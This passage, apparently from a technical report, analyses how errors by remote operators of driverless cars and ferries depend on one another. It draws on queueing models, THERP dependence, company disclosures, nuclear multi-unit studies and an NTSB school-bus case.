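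Hickert and colleagues also calculate that, with the same number of supervisors, combining path sharing with making room reduces the fraction of unsupervised merges by three to four orders of magnitude on average. They use the formula above, which assumes that requests arrive independently. (The formula also holds when requests arrive faster than one supervisor could handle them, as they do by a wide margin in Los Angeles, although both papers state otherwise.) The peaks in the table do not depend on the independence assumption, since they come from reconstructed traffic and include its rush hours. But they describe one ordinary Wednesday in August 2018, and a storm or a power cut could produce a much higher peak. They also leave out breaks and the time a supervisor needs between tasks.

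A ferry company could limit overlapping alerts more simply. While the operator deals with one ferry, the system could hold the others at the quay, where waiting is safe. Only ferries already under way could then send the busy operator an urgent alert.

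## When the operator is more than one person

A company can also deal with overlapping alerts by putting a second person on duty. The calculations for the ferries then need another look, because they rest on a single-operator assumption with four premises:

- The same person receives every alert.
- That person alone decides how to respond.
- Nobody else can catch an error in time.
- The person's condition, such as tiredness, worry or a mistaken belief, carries over to the next alert.

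If one operator misses ferry A's alert and a colleague answers ferry B's, the first operator's tiredness and worry cannot affect the second answer. A cluttered screen or a misleading checklist can still affect it, because both people use it. Giving the second alert to a colleague therefore removes only part of the dependence, and the analyst has to work out which part.

### How services share the work in 2026

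The fullest public description of deployed services is in letters that seven US companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. The first is from Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks. None of the companies describes an operator with a fixed set of vehicles.

The first premise does not hold at Waymo, Tesla or Zoox. According to Waymo's letter, its system matches each request from a car with a free agent trained for that type of request. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the agent then returns to a general pool and takes a request from another car. At Tesla, operators watch a queue of requests and connect only to the vehicle that the software assigns. Zoox tracks how busy its staff are, and can move a session to another centre, call in more people or reduce the number of robotaxis available.

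The letters also describe who checks the work and how long people do it:

| Company | Checks on the operator | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Reviews recorded sessions | 12-hour day or night shifts |
| May Mobility | Managers observe some shifts live | About 7 hours of active work, with 10 minutes' break for every 75 minutes |
| Motional | Supervisors on site for difficult cases | Not stated |
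| Tesla | Team leads audit a random sample | Typically 7.5 hours of active work |
| Waymo | Supervisors give live support and review a sample | Shifts such as 5 am to 2 pm |
| Zoox | Supervisors monitor performance live | Not stated |

The third premise also fails on paper, but in practice a supervisor has little chance to correct an answer that takes a few seconds, and an audit finds the error after the vehicle has acted on it. This delay also weakens the rules for taking operators off duty. Waymo says it decertifies an agent instantly for a mistake and requires more training before the agent returns, and Tesla takes operators off duty if an audit reveals a gap in their knowledge. These rules break the link between one error and the next only once somebody has noticed the first. Until then, the same person keeps answering with whatever misunderstanding caused the error.

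Someone on board can sometimes catch an error as well. Tesla's passengers can ask for help and talk to an operator, and a crew member on a ferry could see a boat that the operator ashore had missed. But robotaxis also drive empty between trips, so an analyst cannot assume that someone is always on board.

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) specifies that the 70 include its Event Response Team, the senior US-based staff who deal with collisions and the police. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), a Swedish trade report based on a newsletter, compares Waymo's ratio with 40 cars per operator at the Chinese company WeRide, up from 10 a year earlier, and 20 at its competitor Pony AI. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide has one operator for every three vehicles.

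These ratios are a poor measure of workload. No Waymo agent watches 43 cars, part of the fleet is off the road at any moment, and Waymo treats its real operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential. Its other figures give a rough upper limit on the time agents spend per trip. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars complete about 400,000 paid trips in that time. Agents can therefore spend an average of at most 106 seconds on each trip, including time on cars that are driving empty. The true figure must be lower, because the queue would grow without limit if agents were never idle.

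### What a pool gains and what it loses

In the earlier queueing example, one operator looked after 20 vehicles, was busy half the time, and left 42% of alerts waiting more than a minute. Now suppose that two operators share 40 vehicles, and whoever is free takes the next alert. Each is still busy half the time. The probability that an alert waits longer than t becomes:

P(wait > t) = [2ρ²/(1 + ρ)] × e^(−2(1 − ρ)t/s)

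With ρ = 0.5, an average handling time s of 3 minutes and t = 1 minute, as before, the result is 0.24. Larger pools do better still:

| Operators | Vehicles | Average wait | Alerts that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3 minutes | 42% |
| 2 | 40 | 1 minute | 24% |
| 4 | 80 | 16 seconds | 9% |
| 10 | 200 | 1 second | 0.7% |

Pooling helps when one operator would otherwise be idle while an alert waits for the other. It doesn't help when both are busy. If half of the 40 vehicles send an alert at the same time and each alert takes exactly three minutes to handle, the average wait is 13.5 minutes, the same as for one operator with ten simultaneous alerts. Pooling would have done little for Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut. Dividing the staff by skill also shrinks the pool, because a request that only the Event Response Team can handle has to wait for one of its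 members even if other agents are free.

But an operator who always watches the same 20 vehicles may know that one ferry's camera fogs up in the morning, or remember what the ferry was doing ten minutes ago, while a pooled operator has to find out. If finding out adds 30 seconds to the average three minutes, the share of alerts that wait over a minute rises from 24% to 34%. If it adds about 53 seconds, the two operators lose the whole advantage of pooling.

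Unfamiliarity could also cause more wrong answers. Suppose alerts expire after 60 seconds and the basic HEP is 0.1. With separate groups of vehicles, 27% of alerts expire and the overall HEP is 0.34. With a shared queue, only 14% expire, so the HEP for answered alerts could rise to 0.24, more than double the basic HEP, before the shared queue did worse. The acceptable rise would be smaller if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

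How much an operator benefits from knowing a particular vehicle probably depends on the fleet. Thousands of robotaxis with the same sensors and software behave much alike, and an operator needs little of a vehicle's history to answer a question that takes seconds. But a company running three ferries on one canal might prefer to send a repeated alert to the person who handled the previous one.

That choice affects dependence. If s is now the probability that the same person receives the next alert, the degree of dependence across the pool is:

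a = s × (a for the same person) + (1 − s) × (a for different people)

Suppose the dependence a is 0.5 when the same person answers both alerts and 0.05 when different people do. With one operator, a miss raises the HEP for the next alert from 0.1 to 0.55. With two operators equally likely to take the next alert, the HEP rises to 0.35, and with 70 it rises to 0.15. In a large pool, the same person rarely answers both alerts, so the value of a for different people determines nearly all of the result. The 0.05 used here is THERP's low level, and a shared fault could make the true value much higher.

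### Different people, same mistake

Two people who have no contact can still make the same error if they see the same misleading display. Suppose that in 5% of requests the display is so misleading that everyone answers wrongly, and that in the other 95% each person independently has a 5% chance of error. Each person then has an overall HEP of 0.0975. If the first person gets a request wrong, the probability that a second person gets it wrong too is 0.54. The degree of dependence is 0.49, close to the 0.5 of THERP's high level.

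Shared causes of error matter to a company that wants a second agent to confirm risky answers. If the two agents' errors were independent, the check would reduce wrong answers from 9.75% to about 1%. With the misleading display, it reduces them only to 5.2%. Repairing the display would reduce wrong answers about as much as hiring the second agent. Giving the second agent a different camera view would also help, because it would remove the shared cause of error.

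Contact between people can also make one person's errors depend on another's. At the large panels of an older control room, colleagues could see which switch an operator reached for. Two people at separate screens have to tell each other what they are doing, and a spoken summary can pass on a mistake. If an operator tells a colleague "ferry A's sensor is playing up again", the colleague may save a minute checking a false detection, or may ignore a real boat.

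A shift change carries the same risk. In an earlier example, a false belief gave one operator's misses a degree of dependence of 0.3. If a new operator takes over and the handover passes on that belief half the time, the dependence falls to 0.15. A handover with no notes would reduce it to zero, but the new operator would then know nothing about the vehicles. Waymo's agents should have little to hand over, because they don't keep the same vehicles between requests, while an operator halfway through guiding a ferry has much more to explain. The example shifts in Waymo's letter also overlap by an hour.

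The second premise fails where a dispatcher passes alerts to the operators, because two people must then handle each alert correctly. If the dispatcher overlooks 5% of alerts and the operators mishandle 10% of those they receive, the overall HEP is 1 − (0.95 × 0.9), or 0.145. All four premises can still hold for the dispatcher's step, because one person still sees every alert in sequence. A dispatcher who decides that a certain alarm is always false will withhold it from every operator.

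Software increasingly sorts the requests. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers, so a slow answer often has no consequences. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026, because the cars had learned to change lanes around them.

Changes like these can raise the human error probability (HEP) while making the service safer. Suppose people handle 80 easy requests with an HEP of 0.02 and 20 hard ones with an HEP of 0.2. They make 5.6 errors on average, for an average HEP of 0.056. If the software correctly resolves 70 of the easy requests, people make 4.2 errors on average in the remaining 30, and the average HEP rises to 0.14. An analyst who used last year's HEP would underestimate the average HEP for the requests that still reach a person.

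### Accidents at several reactors

Nuclear analysts met a similar problem when they began studying accidents that affect several reactors on one site, as at Fukushima in 2011. Their dependence methods covered the crew on shift at one reactor. In *Dependency Analysis of Human Failures in Multi-unit Scenarios*, Park, Arigi and colleagues (2022) examined what changes when the risk model covers a whole site. They reviewed 818 minimal combinations of failures from a model of the nine reactors at Kori in South Korea.

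In 391 of the combinations, different reactors had different initiating events. In 337, the reactors were in different states, for example with one at full power and another shut down for maintenance. Another 189 involved emergency organisations outside the control room, and four involved staff or equipment that the reactors had to share. (Some combinations belong to more than one group.)

Nuclear emergency organisations are the closest parallel to a remote operations centre. In South Korea, control-room crews hand over decision-making to a technical support centre within an hour of a radiation emergency being declared. One such centre covers two reactors. In one scenario, both reactors lose their normal means of condensing steam, and each reactor's own control-room crew fails to start shutdown cooling. An hour later, the support centre is making the decisions for both reactors. It fails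 to order a change of water supply, and then fails to order an emergency method of removing heat.

Park and colleagues therefore assessed dependence between the last failure at one reactor and the same failure at the other. In another scenario, an action at one reactor could depend on three earlier failures, one at the same reactor and two at its neighbour. They judged that it depended most on the equivalent action at the neighbour, because the same centre decided both. A rule based only on location would probably have missed this link, since the two actions concern different reactors.

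When several earlier failures could influence an action, Park and colleagues count only the strongest link. This is right if all the links have the same cause, such as one mistaken diagnosis in the support centre. If the causes are separate, it underestimates the conditional HEP. With a basic HEP of 0.01 and one link at each of THERP's high, moderate and low levels, the strongest link alone gives a conditional HEP of 0.505, while three separate causes together give 0.597. The difference is small here because one link is much stronger than the others. With three separate links at the moderate level, the conditional HEP would be 0.38, but counting only one link would give 0.15.

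The four combinations with shared resources include a site without normal or backup power. Each reactor has its own mobile generator, but there are too few staff to install both at once. The analysts assumed that the staff would install the generator for the higher-priority reactor first. The other reactor has to wait even if the first installation goes perfectly, as ferry B does when its operator is busy with ferry A.

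In a fleet, it is useful to identify whoever makes decisions that affect several vehicles, such as a dispatcher, an emergency team or the person who writes the instructions for all of the agents. If one of them is wrong, the outcomes are not independent, even with separate operators at the desks.

Other features transfer less well. A support centre takes over after an hour, while a remote assistant may have only seconds. Nine reactors form 36 pairs, which analysts can examine one by one, but 3,000 cars form about 4.5 million. A fleet analysis would have to start from the shared causes and model each as a separate event. Park and colleagues also left calculating dependence levels to a later study, so their paper helps an analyst decide which errors to connect but gives no values for how strong each connection is.

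### Tracing failures between people and machines

Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, also count the vehicle as a member of the team. They take a model of how nuclear crews gather information, decide and act, and adapt its performance shaping factors (PSFs) to remote operators and automated vehicles. Some new factors describe the team, such as whether its members understand their roles, how well they communicate and who takes the lead when operators disagree. Others apply human conditions to the machine. For instance, "system maturity" is the vehicle's equivalent of experience, and covers the range of situations in its data and tests.

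Correa-Jullian and colleagues do not expect individual differences between vehicles in a fleet, since the vehicles share a design. This complicates dependence, because a weakness in one vehicle is then a weakness in all of them, and different operators will receive the same kind of poor information from different vehicles. They identify factors but do not measure them. They also link the number of vehicles per operator to how often the operator has to switch tasks, but do not estimate the relationship.

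Human-System Interaction in Autonomy (H-SIA), a method that Ramos and others developed for autonomous ships, attempts to trace how a failure passes from one member of the team to another, which a list of factors does not show. The analyst first draws an event sequence diagram, which is similar to an event tree, and then does a concurrent task analysis. This analysis breaks down the tasks of each person and machine separately, sets them side by side, and marks every point where one needs something from another. A failure at one of these points can then lead to a failure elsewhere. Fault trees can combine the results.

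Suppose ferry B sends an alert to a dispatcher, who assigns it to one of two operators. A side-by-side analysis could reveal failures like these:

| Where the failure starts | What happens next | How it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Ferry B reports the wrong cause | The dispatcher picks an operator without the right training | The operator chooses a bad manoeuvre |
| The dispatcher picks a busy operator | The alert waits while the other operator is free | The operator answers late |
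| The operator selects ferry A by mistake | Ferry A receives a valid command | Ferry A moves and ferry B does not |

All three would probably be recorded as the operator's errors, but only the third starts with the operator. If the dispatcher keeps choosing the busier operator, that person's misses will also cluster, and an analyst who looked only at the operator might mistake this for the effect of one miss on the next.

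*Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems* (Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues, 2024) applies concurrent task analysis to a road fleet at the University of California, Los Angeles, together with event sequence diagrams, fault trees and a method for finding unsafe interactions between parts of a system. The model fleet has three decision-makers: the vehicles, an operations centre that oversees them and a maintenance centre that inspects and repairs them. A separate developer sets the conditions in which the vehicles may drive without a person on board.

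Ma and colleagues identified 20 hazard scenarios and ranked them on qualitative scales of severity, controllability and relative frequency. They stress the importance of reliable and secure communication between vehicles and operators. They also assign part of the responsibility to the company that runs the fleet, through training, working conditions and the decision to dispatch a vehicle. An inspection error at the maintenance centre, for example, could leave several vehicles with the same fault, so that several operators receive similar alerts on the same day.

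The scales are qualitative, so the study gives no HEPs or degrees of dependence. A concurrent task analysis can supply the structure that THERP's equations lack by showing who receives what from whom, and who could notice that it is wrong. An analyst would still need data for every link, and the number of links grows quickly as people or machines are added.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

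US investigators have published one case in enough detail to trace an error from a remote assistant to a vehicle. It appears in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way correctly stopped. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

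*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The report argues that this incident casts doubt on the claim, and the objection is a good one. A car can check some kinds of advice against its own sensors. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But a car asks an agent whether a bus has active signals because it can't determine the answer confidently itself. It is therefore least able to catch an agent's errors on the questions it sends to an agent. A fault tree that multiplied the agent's HEP by the car's average rate of failing to reject bad advice would underestimate the probability of this kind of accident.

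In the report, the senator also asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or had a slow connection, two of the senator's concerns about Waymo's staff in the Philippines. Neither explanation seems likely, because this agent was in Michigan and Waymo gives a typical delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres. The agent may have inferred from the cars that had already driven past that the bus was not loading. The agent may also have felt pressure to answer quickly, since Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness. The NTSB opened its investigation in January and has not yet given a cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at the time that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months.

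The car had already stopped when it sent its question, so a late answer might have been harmless, but the wrong answer set it moving. For requests like this, an analyst should estimate the probability of a wrong answer separately from the probability of no answer, because both count as misses but only a wrong answer sends the car past the bus. The company could also accept a "yes" from one agent but require a second agent, with a different view of the bus, to confirm a "no".

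A software defect also caused some of these errors. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. The remedy was new software, which Waymo had already installed before the wrong answer in January.

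NHTSA later opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, in November 2026, because most of the incidents had happened after the company said the remedy was in place, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The NTSB is also looking at a case from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Neither report says whether a remote agent took part in the later incidents.

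The remedy depends on whether the cars drove on by themselves or agents gave wrong answers. Better software could solve the first problem, but for the second the company would also have to change the question, the camera view or the training. Several wrong answers from different agents would suggest a shared cause, while several from one agent would suggest a personal misunderstanding. The published documents describe one wrong answer but not how that agent handled the next request, so they can't be used to estimate dependence.

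### Legal rules on supervising several systems

According to the senator's report, the US has no federal standards for remote assistance, so there is no national limit on how many vehicles one person may support. Individual permissions can include conditions. Zoox says that its federal exemption expressly allows remote guidance and requires training and reporting, and that its training also follows California's rules.

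Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles, requires "technical supervision" by a natural person. This person must be able to deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. Most of the duties begin with a signal from the vehicle, so the supervisor does not have to watch it constantly. The Act sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor.

The International Maritime Organization's work on a code for autonomous ships starts from the principle that every ship has a human master, who may be on shore. The master is responsible for the ship, but someone else may answer its next alert. For example, a master on shore could be legally responsible for a ferry while a colleague from a pool of operators steers it and a dispatcher decides which of them receives the alarm.

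Rules based on responsibility also do little to limit workload. A limit of 20 vehicles per person would permit every workload in the earlier queueing table, from 17% to 83%. A regulator who wanted to prevent overload would do better to limit how long urgent alerts may wait, and to require the company to show that it can meet that limit when many vehicles need help at the same time.
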